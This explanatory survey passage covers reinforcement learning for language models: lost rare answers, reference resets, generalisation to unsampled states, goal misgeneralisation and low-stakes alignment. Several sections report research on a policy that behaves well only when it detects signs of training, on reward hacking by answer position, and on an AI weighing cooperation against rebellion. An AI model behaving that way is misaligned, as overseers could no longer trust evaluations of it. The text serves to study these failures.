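When response coverage is good, we hardly need training to find a best answer. If the base model gives a best answer with probability 1/6, drawing 26 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one succeeds 99% of the time. We might expect training from such a model to be quick.

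Huang and colleagues prove that a best answer can become very unlikely during training even when the base model gives one fairly often. For any target shortfall ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with a single prompt on which the base model gives a best answer with probability at least 1/6. REINFORCE then trains a separate parameter for each answer, using exact gradients. Before the policy settles within ε of the optimum, the probability of a best answer falls to about e^(−c/√ε), where c is a constant. The number of updates needed is at least proportional to the inverse of that probability. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 multiplies the exponent by ten.

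A small example shows how the best answer can start to become less likely even as the average reward rises. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has probability 0.2, a slightly worse one earns 0.95 and has probability 0.7, and a bad one earns 0 and has probability 0.1. The average reward is 0.865. The gradient is 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.027 for the best answer's parameter and 0.7 × 0.085 = 0.060 for the slightly worse one's. After a step of size 1, the average reward rises to 0.876, but the probability of the best answer falls from 0.200 to 0.198. In this example the fall is slight and later reverses. In the constructed problem, the probability keeps falling until it is almost zero, and the average reward then barely changes for a long time.

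### Why a penalty for leaving the base model fails

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(policy's probability / base model's probability) over the policy's own answers. The theorem holds for any strength of this penalty.

The penalty for diverging from the base model does little to stop the policy from losing an answer, partly because the penalty must be weak. Training has to move the policy a long way from the base model to reach a high reward, so the penalty's weight can be at most of order ε if the final shortfall in reward is to be ε. This form of divergence also increases very little when an answer is lost. Suppose the policy stops giving an answer that had probability 1/6 and otherwise keeps the base model's proportions. The divergence is then only log(6/5),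 or about 0.18, although the response coverage is infinite. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty for losing the best answer altogether would be less than 0.002 in reward.

This is a worst-case result, and a fixed penalty can still be useful. In Plyusov and colleagues' experiments, adding such a penalty to GRPO with groups of eight raised pass@256 to 72.0%, higher than with F-GRPO, and barely changed pass@1.

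### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee holds again if the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the policy instead of the base model. Training proceeds in rounds, and the current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each one. The penalty can be strong because each round needs to produce only a small improvement.

If a round finds the exact optimum of its penalised objective, the new policy is

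π_new(answer) ∝ π_old(answer) × e^(η × reward)

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The multiplier depends only on the reward and not on how common the answer is. In the three-answer example with η = 1, one round raises the best answer from 0.200 to 0.222, whereas the ordinary gradient step lowered it. (With exact calculations, this is the same update as the natural policy gradient's.)

After t exact rounds, the shortfall is at most log(C_base)/(ηt), where C_base is the base model's response coverage. For C_base = 6 and η = 1, 180 rounds bring the policy within 0.01 of the optimum. Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues therefore prove a second version that requires all rounds to come close enough to their exact solutions. If they do, then on at least about 80% of prompts, the policy keeps at least half the base model's probability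 of giving a best answer throughout 180 rounds of training.

They apply this to simplified versions of several widely used algorithms and show that the numbers of samples and updates needed grow only polynomially with C_base and 1/ε. For one version of PPO, the algorithm on which GRPO builds, both are proportional to C_base/ε³, ignoring logarithms and other problem-dependent factors. The full guarantee assumes that training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features, and that the reward is a linear function of those features. Fine-tuning a whole network satisfies neither condition exactly. But developers had already adopted resets, including to train the DeepSeek and Kimi models.

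Resets preserve whatever chance the base model has of giving a best answer, but they can't create a chance where there was none. If that chance is close to zero, C_base is very large, and so is the bound.

### Other remedies from 2026

One alternative is to change the objective so that rare successes count for more, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) does with TailRL. When answers are either right or wrong, TailRL maximises the logarithm of the success probability p instead of p itself. This divides the gradient by p, so a prompt the model solves 1% of the time gets 50 times the weight of one it solves half the time. For graded rewards, TailRL applies the same idea to the probability of exceeding each possible reward level.

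One test of TailRL used a model that rewrote slow C++ programs. The reward for a correct rewrite was its speed-up, so copying the original program had a reward of 1. At the start, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. The model trained with GRPO learned to copy, and the best of 1,024 attempts ran at an average of 0.98 times the original speed. With TailRL, the best attempt averaged 7.7 times the original speed. However, with N answers per prompt, the weight on a rare success can't exceed N. If the model solves a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, a success gets a weight of about 16 in groups of 16, instead of 10,000. A group without a success still gives no signal when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

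Training can also store rare successes so that the policy doesn't have to find them again. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) used tasks such as graph colouring, where a program can check whether two correct answers are really different solutions. Their method, Re:Max, keeps one example of each solution found for a training prompt and trains on all of them equally often. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it raised pass@8 by 90% compared with GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and it produced 1.9 times as many effectively different solutions. Replaying solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them preserved less variety. D'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that replay retains only solutions that sampling has already found.

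When every answer in a group fails, the training signal has to come from something other than the reward. Yang, Cai and colleagues propose ranking failed attempts by the share of steps that led to an observation that was new within that attempt. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 86.7% to 92.2%. Randomly shuffling the scores among the failed attempts reduced the success rate to 78.1%, so the ranking mattered. But the ranking is a weak guide to how close an attempt came to succeeding. When the researchers resumed pairs of failed attempts, the one with more new observations succeeded 4.5% of the time and the other 3.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

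Zhang and colleagues use a known correct solution when every answer in a sampled group fails. They give the solution to a slowly updated copy of the model, then train the model to move its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the copy. If any answer in the group succeeds, they use ordinary GRPO instead, because imitating the copy is not the same as maximising reward. On questions from four sciences, average accuracy was 70.31%, compared with 56.67% for GRPO. The method can supply information about an answer that the model has never sampled, but only if someone already has the solution.

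### New abilities or sharper old ones?

These results bear on a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds to a language model. One view is that training only does *sharpening*, which means making the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Plyusov and colleagues cite several 2025 studies that support this view, some of which found that trained models do worse than their base models when both get enough attempts. They also cite studies that reached the opposite conclusion, including ProRL, in which longer training appeared to extend the range of problems a model could solve. ProRL also reset its reference policy periodically, which should help according to Huang and colleagues' theory.

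The newest experiments support both sides. In the Qwen2.5-7B comparison, GRPO with groups of eight more than tripled the model's single-answer accuracy but reduced pass@256 from 70.5% to 64.1%. On tests outside mathematics, the base model's pass@256 was 70.7%, and no version trained with groups of eight matched it. D'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three algorithms on five kinds of task. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the model's correct solutions were less varied after training than before.

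They also found very little variety in leading commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same graph gave only 1.16 different colourings on average. This is weaker evidence for sharpening because they did not compare these models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. A model that always gives the same correct colouring also still succeeds at the task.

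However, the decline in pass@256 depends on the algorithm. CISPO, a relative of GRPO that limits the influence of older samples differently, raised the same Qwen model's pass@256 in mathematics from 70.5% to 73.2%, and adding the F-GRPO weighting raised it to 76.8%. Plyusov and colleagues also chose which version of each trained baseline to test by its single-answer accuracy, which may have put those baselines at a disadvantage on pass@256.

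Pass@256 is an imperfect test of ability. Some of the problems came from the AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so a model with 256 attempts will sometimes be right by luck. Whether an ability counts as new also depends on the number of attempts. Ramasubramanian and colleagues started training from policies that found the shortest path through a maze about 0.01% of the time. TailRL learned from these policies, while the standard methods failed to learn reliably. If every maze had that success rate, the initial policy would solve about 2.5% of them in 256 attempts, so the trained policy's ability would look new. It would no longer look new with 100,000 attempts, because the initial policy would solve nearly all of the mazes.

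All training is strictly sharpening, because a softmax policy gives every possible answer some positive probability, but this definition is not very useful for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises that rate to 95% per step, the model will succeed 36% of the time, even if no training group contained a complete solution of that length. Whether better performance on sampled problems carries over in this way depends on how the network generalises, which the tail-miss formula leaves out.

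The experiments are strong evidence that GRPO with groups of about eight samples narrows the range of correct answers in small models. The effect changes with the group size, the objective and the algorithm, so the experiments don't show that reinforcement learning must cause it. The controlled comparisons before and after training used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how far longer training can extend the abilities of the largest models.

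## What sampled states settle about behaviour in unsampled states

Many of the results so far describe tabular policies, which learn nothing about states they have never visited. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so each update also changes its behaviour in states that were absent from the data. Training can therefore make a policy act well in situations it wasn't trained on, but it can also damage behaviour that nobody was measuring.

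### How an update reaches other states

A policy with two actions might describe each state s by a list of numbers, its features φ(s), and take the first action with probability σ(θ · φ(s)). The dot means multiplying each feature by its parameter and adding the results. A training step that makes the first action more likely in state s adds a multiple of φ(s) to θ. In a different state s′, θ · φ(s′) then changes by the same multiple of φ(s) · φ(s′), which measures how similar the two states' features are.

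Suppose both actions start at 50% in every state, every feature list has length 1, and one step raises the first action to 73% in s. In a state s′ whose similarity to s is 0.6, the same step raises it to 65%. With similarity 0 it stays at 50%, and with similarity −0.5 it falls to 38%. In a table, any two different states have similarity 0. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the first action is right in s′, so the change carries over to similar states even where that action is wrong.

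*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, one reinforcement learning update changes a language model's next-token probabilities for any text by a sum over the training samples. Each sample's contribution is proportional to its reward and to a measure of its similarity to that text. The paper extends an analysis of fine-tuning from *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025).

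One part of that measure compares the texts' features directly. Tomihari found that this similarity averaged 0.61 between different samples in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, so every pair had some similarity, whereas two rows of a table have none. When this similarity is never negative, the direct part of a rewarded update favours the sampled token over all others in every context. Finer distinctions between contexts have to come from the other part, which reflects how training changes the features.

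Nie measured such side effects in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Aggressive supervised fine-tuning on school mathematics lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 0.436 to 0.364 and on a truthfulness test from 0.300 to 0.245. It even lowered the mathematics score, from 0.448 to 0.420. Gentler fine-tuning raised the mathematics score to 0.512 and left the other two almost unchanged. A short run of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score less, to 0.472, and also had little effect on the other two.

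### Why the evaluations leave several policies open

If training affects unsampled states, do good results on the sampled ones show that the policy will behave well in the rest? There is a simple argument that they can't show this by themselves:

1. Training evaluates the policy in finitely many states.
2. Many policies behave identically in all of those states.
3. Some of those policies behave differently in other states.
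4. The evaluations alone therefore do not determine how the trained policy behaves in those other states.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how flexible the policy is. It fails for a thermostat with one adjustable threshold. If the thermostat heats at 18.9 degrees and not at 19.1, we know what it does at every temperature outside that range. A table with a separate entry for each state is the opposite extreme. With 100 unsampled states and two actions in each, 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰, act identically in every sampled state. A network with billions of parameters is less flexible than a table, but far closer to the table than to the thermostat.

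The third premise follows almost automatically, since two different policies that agree on every sampled state must differ on at least one unsampled state. But the argument doesn't rule out that this difference is harmless.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result for honesty. One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. It could learn to report its own best estimate or to predict which answer the developers would mark as correct. If the developers' marks are always right during training, both policies get full marks. But if the wind gauge jams at zero and the developers don't notice, the first policy may infer from the other measurements that it is windy, while the second answers that there is no wind.

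Their theorem is that no training strategy based on feedback that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest policy, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem establishes that the wrong policy is possible but gives no probability for it. It also doesn't rule out a guarantee for strategies that use something other than behaviour, such as a model's internal computations.

### What the training procedure adds

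Training favours some of the policies that fit the data over others, because it starts from particular parameters and changes them in a particular way. This *inductive bias* is why networks generalise at all, but the question remains whether training selects the policy we want.

A small calculation shows how the selection can go either way. Suppose a game character earns a reward for reaching a coin, and in training the coin is always to the right. The policy has two features. The first is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The second marks the right-hand side of the screen and always equals 2, because the network represents screen position more strongly. Starting from θ = (0, 0), every update adds a multiple of (1, 2). By the time θ = (1, 2), the character moves right with probability σ(5), or 99%.

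With the coin on the left, the features are (−1, 2) and the probability of moving right is σ(3), or 95%, so the character usually moves away from the coin. If the network instead represents the coin with strength 2 and the screen position with strength 1, training ends with the same 99% probability of moving right, but the character moves towards a coin on the left 95% of the time. The rewards were identical in both cases, and only the relative strength of the features differed.

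The policy's starting point can also determine its behaviour in unsampled states. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that follows one of several fixed policies, with adjustable probabilities. Suppose it follows two equally good policies with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and a useless one with probability 0.4. If the good policies get a reward of 1 and the useless one gets 0, a gradient step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.47, 0.22 and 0.31. The first good policy was 2 times as likely as the second and is now 2.17 times as likely. They prove that this ratio keeps rising under exact gradient ascent. This is the same mechanism that made rare correct solutions rarer, but here the two good policies may differ in states that training never samples.

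Behaviour in unsampled states can be predictable in practice. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained some of them on a second target. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. To check whether the choices were consistent, they fitted a single score per object for each agent trained without distracting objects. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting, although training had not required consistent preferences.

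The preferences also depended systematically on the training history. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. A model with the same 57 fitted parameters for all agents predicted their preferences from the sequence of training targets alone. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two.

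This is good evidence that behaviour outside the training data has a structure researchers can learn, but it comes from one network design in one kind of maze. An earlier maze experiment found the opposite preference, for colour over shape. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so anyone relying on a general rule about shape would usually have predicted the wrong object.

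### Average performance on the same distribution

Statistical learning theory gives one guarantee about unsampled states that doesn't require knowing the inductive bias. Training chooses the policy after seeing the data, and the guarantee has to allow for this because, among many policies, some will do well on the sample by luck, and training tends to find them.

A *uniform-convergence bound* solves this by covering every available policy at once. Suppose there are N possible policies, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the n sampled episodes are independent. For one policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its sample average is off by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to any of the N policies is at most N times as large. Setting that equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

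|J_train(θ) − Ĵ_n(θ)| ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)) for every policy at once

A policy with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ versions. With a million episodes, the sampling gap is then at most about 0.074 with 95% confidence, whichever version training produces. For a model with 7 billion such parameters, bringing that bound down to 0.1 takes about four trillion independent prompts. Counting policies gives a crude bound, and networks usually generalise much better than it suggests. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game that generates an unlimited supply of levels, and reported that with enough training levels and time, the algorithms it tested learned a nearly optimal policy for all levels.

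Even a tight bound concerns only the average. If a policy scores perfectly on the sample and the bound is 0.074, it could still fail in every one of a set of states with a total probability of 7.4%. The dangerous state in the running example has probability 10⁻⁸, so failing there would change an average of rewards between 0 and 1 by at most 10⁻⁸. (With the actual loss of 10⁹, the bound is useless for the same reason as before.)

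The bound also applies only to the distribution that was sampled. It limits the sampling gap, and the distribution gap can be large even when the sampling gap is close to zero.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues tested what happens when the distribution changes in just one respect. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained the agent with the coin always at the far right, then tested it with the coin placed at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the policy keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one that earned the reward.

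Success rates can be misleading here, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repetition in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

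Small changes to the training levels were enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level produced an agent that could find them anywhere. The second result is real transfer, since the agent had never seen a coin in the other four fifths.

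These experiments don't show how rare the informative levels can be before training fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies this question in theory and experiment. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose return is within ε of the best possible. If α, the share of training levels that separate the true goal from the proxy, is no larger than ε, a policy that always pursues the proxy can meet that standard despite failing on all of those levels.

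The experiments varied α, the share of levels that separate the proxy from the true goal, from 0.00001 to 0.1 in three small maze games. With a fixed mixture of levels, agents in two of the games pursued the proxy until α reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough, and much longer training helped only slightly. Training sampled these levels many times, and the reward on them was correct. An adversary that selects levels where the policy performs badly lowered the threshold in most cases.

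The same failure can occur in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was right for every question in that set, but the model learned to choose answers by position instead of content.

### From low stakes to astronomical stakes

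Training can also transfer as developers want, even when the situation changes greatly. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, studied whether a model that learns caution with small sums stays cautious with enormous ones. They are concerned about an AI with the wrong goals that must choose between cooperating with people for a modest payment and attempting a rebellion that could win far more. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would take the payment. Developers can realistically train only on small gambles, and some failures in the large ones would be irreversible, so this case falls outside the low-stakes setting.

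The target behaviour is defined exactly by giving a gain of x dollars the value −e^(−0.01x), so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. An even chance of winning $100 or nothing is worth about the same as a certain $38. Above about $1,000 the curve is almost flat, so a far larger prize adds practically nothing and the choice depends on the probability of winning.

The training gambles had prizes of at most $100. One method, supervised fine-tuning, used 1,000 worked answers. A second method replaced 300 of those questions with ones in which two or three options were exactly equally good. A third used 600 pairs of answers, with the risk-averse choice ranked above the one with the higher expected payout. The researchers also tried adjusting the model's internal activations directly.

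| Method (Qwen3-8B) | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with or without ties | about 70% |
| Training on ranked pairs | 52% |
| Adjusting activations | 39% |

The learned caution carried over, at least partially, across 98 orders of magnitude, whereas a table of independent states would have stayed at 2%. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models, but they do not consider the result consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. If a policy chooses safely 70% of the time and its choices are independent, it has only a 3% chance of choosing safely ten times in a row. The gambles were also hypothetical, so the study doesn't show what a model would do with real resources.

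A follow-up, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training may carry over more easily to prizes of a different size than to decisions in a different form. It applied the same three training methods to four newer models, then hid the decision inside a larger task, required a tool call, replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or removed the list of options. On the two Qwen models, the three methods averaged between 0.46 and 0.57 across these four changes. Without a list of options, models often answered in their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble.

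As an alternative, Dhoot and colleagues trained models on a description of a risk-averse character. A copy of the model with the description in its prompt scored the student model's answers to open-ended questions, and the student learned to match the copy without the prompt. With the best of twelve versions, this method scored 0.90 and 0.95 on the Qwen models, but on the two Gemma models the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point where a gamble becomes worthwhile. Character training also increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

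One plausible explanation is that changing $100 to an astronomical sum leaves most of the prompt intact, so the network's features stay similar, while a tool call changes them much more. Neither study measured this. Their results show that an enormous difference in stakes can matter less than a difference in format, though this varies between model families.

### Policies that respond to signs of training

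The unsampled states discussed so far were missing from the training data because they were rare or because the engineers didn't think of them. Unsampled states can also share a feature that the policy responds to. For example, if a policy behaves well whenever it detects signs of training and badly otherwise, every training episode will look good, however many there are. The rule of three then gives an accurate upper bound on the failure rate in training but no information about failures in use.

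Barzdukas and colleagues built a simple model with this property. They put one of two tags, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of the same multiple-choice science questions. They first fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to answer as one of two characters, with roughly equal probability. Alice answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, while Bob does the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on only tag A questions, rewarding correct answers.

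Accuracy under tag A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. On the same questions under tag B, it fell from 0.40 to 0. The update led the model to choose Alice, and that choice carried over to tag B, where Alice refuses. The same pattern appeared in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In a further experiment, tasks were tagged by year. Training on 2025 tasks improved performance on those tasks but left it poor on 2026 and 2027 tasks. More training on 2026 tasks fixed performance on those tasks but not on 2027 tasks. A policy of this kind would always fail on the period that retraining had not reached, even if it were regularly retrained on recent data to keep up with a changing world.

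Barzdukas and colleagues constructed these failures on purpose and describe them as existence proofs, so their numbers don't measure how common such policies are, and ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce a policy like Bob. The artificial tags do have a natural counterpart, though, since there is extensive evidence that leading models can often distinguish artificial tests from real use. This kind of failure requires that ability, but a model can also recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it.

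### Answers on which nobody checked the reward model

Training can also move a policy towards unsampled states when the reward comes from a learned reward model instead of an exact checker. The reward model can be wrong about answers that are rare in its own finite training data, and for those answers the assumption that reward equals true value fails. A policy that maximises the reward will then favour the answers whose scores are too high.

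Suppose a reward model is right about every answer except one, which has probability 0.0001 in its data. That answer is worthless and should score 0, but the model gives it 2. All the others correctly score 0.5. The average error on the data is only 0.0002, but a policy that maximises the score without restriction will always give the worthless answer.

A penalty for moving away from the base policy helps only if it is strong. In the earlier formula for an exact round of penalised training, a larger η means a weaker penalty. If the base policy has the same probabilities as the data, the worthless answer's probability after that round is 0.2% for η = 2, 15% for η = 5 and 99.7% for η = 10. The reward model and its measured error are the same in all three cases.

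Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch*, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable value. They attribute it mainly to the way optimising the policy changes the distribution. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow the mismatch, and similar problems persist with the kind of penalties used for language models.

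The two results are compatible because how low the average error must be depends on coverage. If an answer has probability q in the data and the average error is e, the error on that answer can be as large as e/q. In the example, this limit is 0.0002/0.0001 = 2, which is the size of the mistake. Ruling out an error of 0.1 on such an answer would require an average error below 0.00001.

High accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't establish that a reward model is accurate on the answers that matter after training. Zhang and colleagues' reward model preferred risk-averse reasoning to the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs, but they did not test how it would score the answers of a policy optimised against it. Razin and colleagues examined the problem more directly by measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers. They found that accuracy was low and that the true reward levelled off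 early. Both results fit the theory, although the experiments did not separate errors outside the reward models' data from errors within it. Collecting new human judgements on the policy's current answers would correct some of these errors, but further optimisation can then move the policy to answers that the new judgements don't cover.

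## Average, tail and worst-case objectives, and when the average is enough

The objective determines how much a bad action in an unsampled state matters. Expected reward weights each outcome by its probability, so a policy can have a high average and still occasionally fail disastrously. Stricter objectives rule this out, but samples give less information about whether a policy meets them.

### Four aims

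Write R for the return of one episode.

- The *expected value* is E[R], the average over all episodes.
- The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. If a fraction α of episodes have a return of q_α or less, then CVaR_α = E[R | R ≤ q_α].
- A *cap on failure probability* requires P(failure) ≤ δ, once someone has defined which episodes count as failures.
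- The *worst case* is the lowest expected return from any state, however improbable that state is.

CVaR with α = 1 is the expected value, and smaller values of α put more weight on bad outcomes. The cap does not account for how bad a failure is, so a loss of 10 and a loss of 10⁹ count the same.

| Aim | Value in the running example | What n independent episodes can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | at most −9 | An estimate with a typical error proportional to 1/√n |
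| CVaR with α = 10⁻³ | about −10,000 | An estimate that depends on about n/1,000 episodes |
| Failure probability | 10⁻⁸ | An upper bound of about 3/n if no episode fails (the rule of three) |
| Worst case | −10⁹ | No bound without further assumptions |

With α = 10⁻³ and a batch of n = 10⁴ episodes, only the ten worst episodes contribute to the tail estimate. Their average has a typical error of about a third of the spread among tail returns. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the general rule that the squared relative error in the tail's average excess over its threshold is roughly proportional to 1/(αn). The gradient estimate has the same problem, because only a fraction α of the episodes contribute to it, while the size of the true gradient does not shrink with α.

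In the running example, the ten worst episodes of a batch will almost always be ordinary episodes with slightly low rewards. The estimated CVaR will then be close to an ordinary reward, although the true CVaR is about −10,000. Switching to a tail objective gives the disaster more weight without making it appear more often in the data.

The worst case is even harder to estimate. After n episodes, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of all episodes are worse than the worst one in the sample, but we don't know how much worse they are. A bound requires an assumption that connects tested states to untested ones. For example, suppose the policy's value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and every state lies within ε of one whose value we know. The worst case is then at most Lε below the lowest known value. But covering all the states soon becomes impractical as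 the number of features grows. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any one feature, 50 tests cover a single feature between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, while ten such features require 50¹⁰ tests, or about 10¹⁷.

### Training on the tail

The standard policy gradient for CVaR sorts a batch by return, keeps the worst fraction α and discards the rest. *Return Capping* (2025) shows how to use every episode. The method rests on a formula for CVaR as a maximum over a number C:

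CVaR_α = max over C of [C − E[max(C − R, 0)]/α]

Since max(C − R, 0) equals C − min(R, C), the best policy for a fixed C is the one with the highest average of min(R, C). We can therefore find it by replacing every return above C with C and maximising the ordinary average. If C is the α-quantile of returns under the policy with the best CVaR, this gives a policy with the best CVaR.

Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a risky one earns 2 but loses 10 once in 100 episodes. With α = 5%, the correct cap is 1.

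| Action | Expected value | CVaR (worst 5%) | Average with returns capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1.88 | −0.4 | 0.89 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training with capped returns selects the safe action instead of the risky one that ordinary training selects. High-scoring episodes still contribute, because they show which actions keep the return out of the tail. *Return Capping* found that using these episodes made learning much more sample-efficient. However, the correct cap depends on the best policy, which nobody knows at the start.

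*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) pursues the same goal by adding a term that raises the tail quantiles of the return. Training can estimate these quantiles from all the data. In test environments where the researchers could check whether behaviour was cautious, the method learned policies with high returns and low tail risk, sometimes where other methods failed.

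Neither method can supply a loss that is missing from the batch. There is a 37% chance that 100 risky episodes contain no loss, in which case every capped return is 1 and the risky action looks exactly as good as the safe one.

### The low-stakes argument

In his 2021 essay on low-stakes alignment, Christiano set out conditions under which none of these stricter aims is necessary. Suppose a system makes T decisions in all. Let U_t(y) be the expected total value if the system makes decision y at step t and an aligned model, one that does what people want, makes every later decision. The argument has four premises:

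1. No single decision changes the expected value by more than ρ, so U_t(y) − U_t(y′) is at most ρ for any two options.
2. Training uses the decisions that actually arise in deployment, and a policy trained on the data so far is in use at most k decisions later.
3. The reward for a decision is right on average, meaning that it is an unbiased estimate of U_t.
4. The learning algorithm's total shortfall against a good policy grows only in proportion to √T.

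The system's total value therefore falls short of an aligned model's by at most the order of ρk√T. This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per decision tends to zero.

To derive this, we first split the total shortfall into one term per decision. Suppose the system makes the first t decisions and the aligned model makes the rest. Moving the handover from t − 1 to t changes only decision t, and the expected loss is the difference in U_t between the aligned model's choice and the system's. Summing these losses from t = 1 to T gives the total shortfall. By the first premise, each term is at most ρ.

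The second step shows where √T comes from. Suppose the loss at each step is a convex function of the parameters θ, and θ* is a good setting at distance D from the starting point. After a gradient step of size η along the gradient g_t, the squared distance to θ* changes by

−2η g_t · (θ_t − θ*) + η²|g_t|²

Convexity guarantees that the shortfall at step t is at most g_t · (θ_t − θ*), so a large shortfall moves θ a long way towards θ*. The squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero. If no gradient is longer than G, adding up the steps gives

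total shortfall ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The best step size makes the right-hand side DG√T. Gradients scale with the size of the losses, so this is of order ρ√T.

One way to handle the delay is to treat each block of k decisions as a single decision that matters up to ρk. There are T/k blocks, so the shortfall is of order ρk√(T/k), or ρ√(kT). Christiano's target of ρk√T is looser than this.

Take T = 10¹⁰ and k = 10⁴, and ignore constant factors.

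| | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall, ρk√T | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
| Shortfall per decision | 0.1 | 10⁸ |
| Shortfall per decision with the tighter bound, ρ√(kT) | 0.001 | 10⁶ |

If each ordinary decision receives a reward of at most 1, a shortfall of 0.1 per decision is tolerable and one of 0.001 is small. With ρ = 10⁹, both bounds are far larger than the total reward the system could receive. Reducing Christiano's bound to 0.1 per decision at that ρ would take 10²⁸ decisions, or about 27 quadrillion years at the running example's 10⁹ uses a day.

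When ρ is 1, the expected loss from the dangerous state in the running example is at most 10⁻⁸ per use, so training can safely ignore that state. States that were absent from earlier training also matter less. The policy may act badly when it first encounters them, but they then enter the training data, and a few bad decisions do little harm.

### Objections to the argument

The fourth premise is proved only for convex losses, and neural network losses are not convex. Christiano acknowledges this but expects a similar bound to hold whenever gradient descent can easily find the aligned model. He says the experiments he knows of fit this expectation, and that he would change his mind if other experiments did not. He also compares the system with an aligned model of similar ability, so an optimisation failure that limits both equally would not count against the argument.

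The long chain in which the exact gradient vanishes shows that the expectation can fail, at least when exploration is poor. Barzdukas and colleagues' year-tagged tasks give a more direct reason for concern. If a policy kept failing on each new year in that way, its shortfall would grow in proportion to T. They built this example deliberately, so it shows that the premise can be false for a neural network, but not that it usually is.

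Another objection is that the policy can be retrained when new situations arise, but the reward must already be correct in them. One commenter on the essay remarked that the training signal then has to do all the generalising that the policy avoids. If the reward consistently favours a choice that is worse by 0.01 per decision, the loss over 10¹⁰ decisions is 10⁸, and no amount of retraining removes it. Christiano replies by lowering the target, so that the system should do as well as the aligned model according to the best available expectations, even if the true consequences take years to appear.

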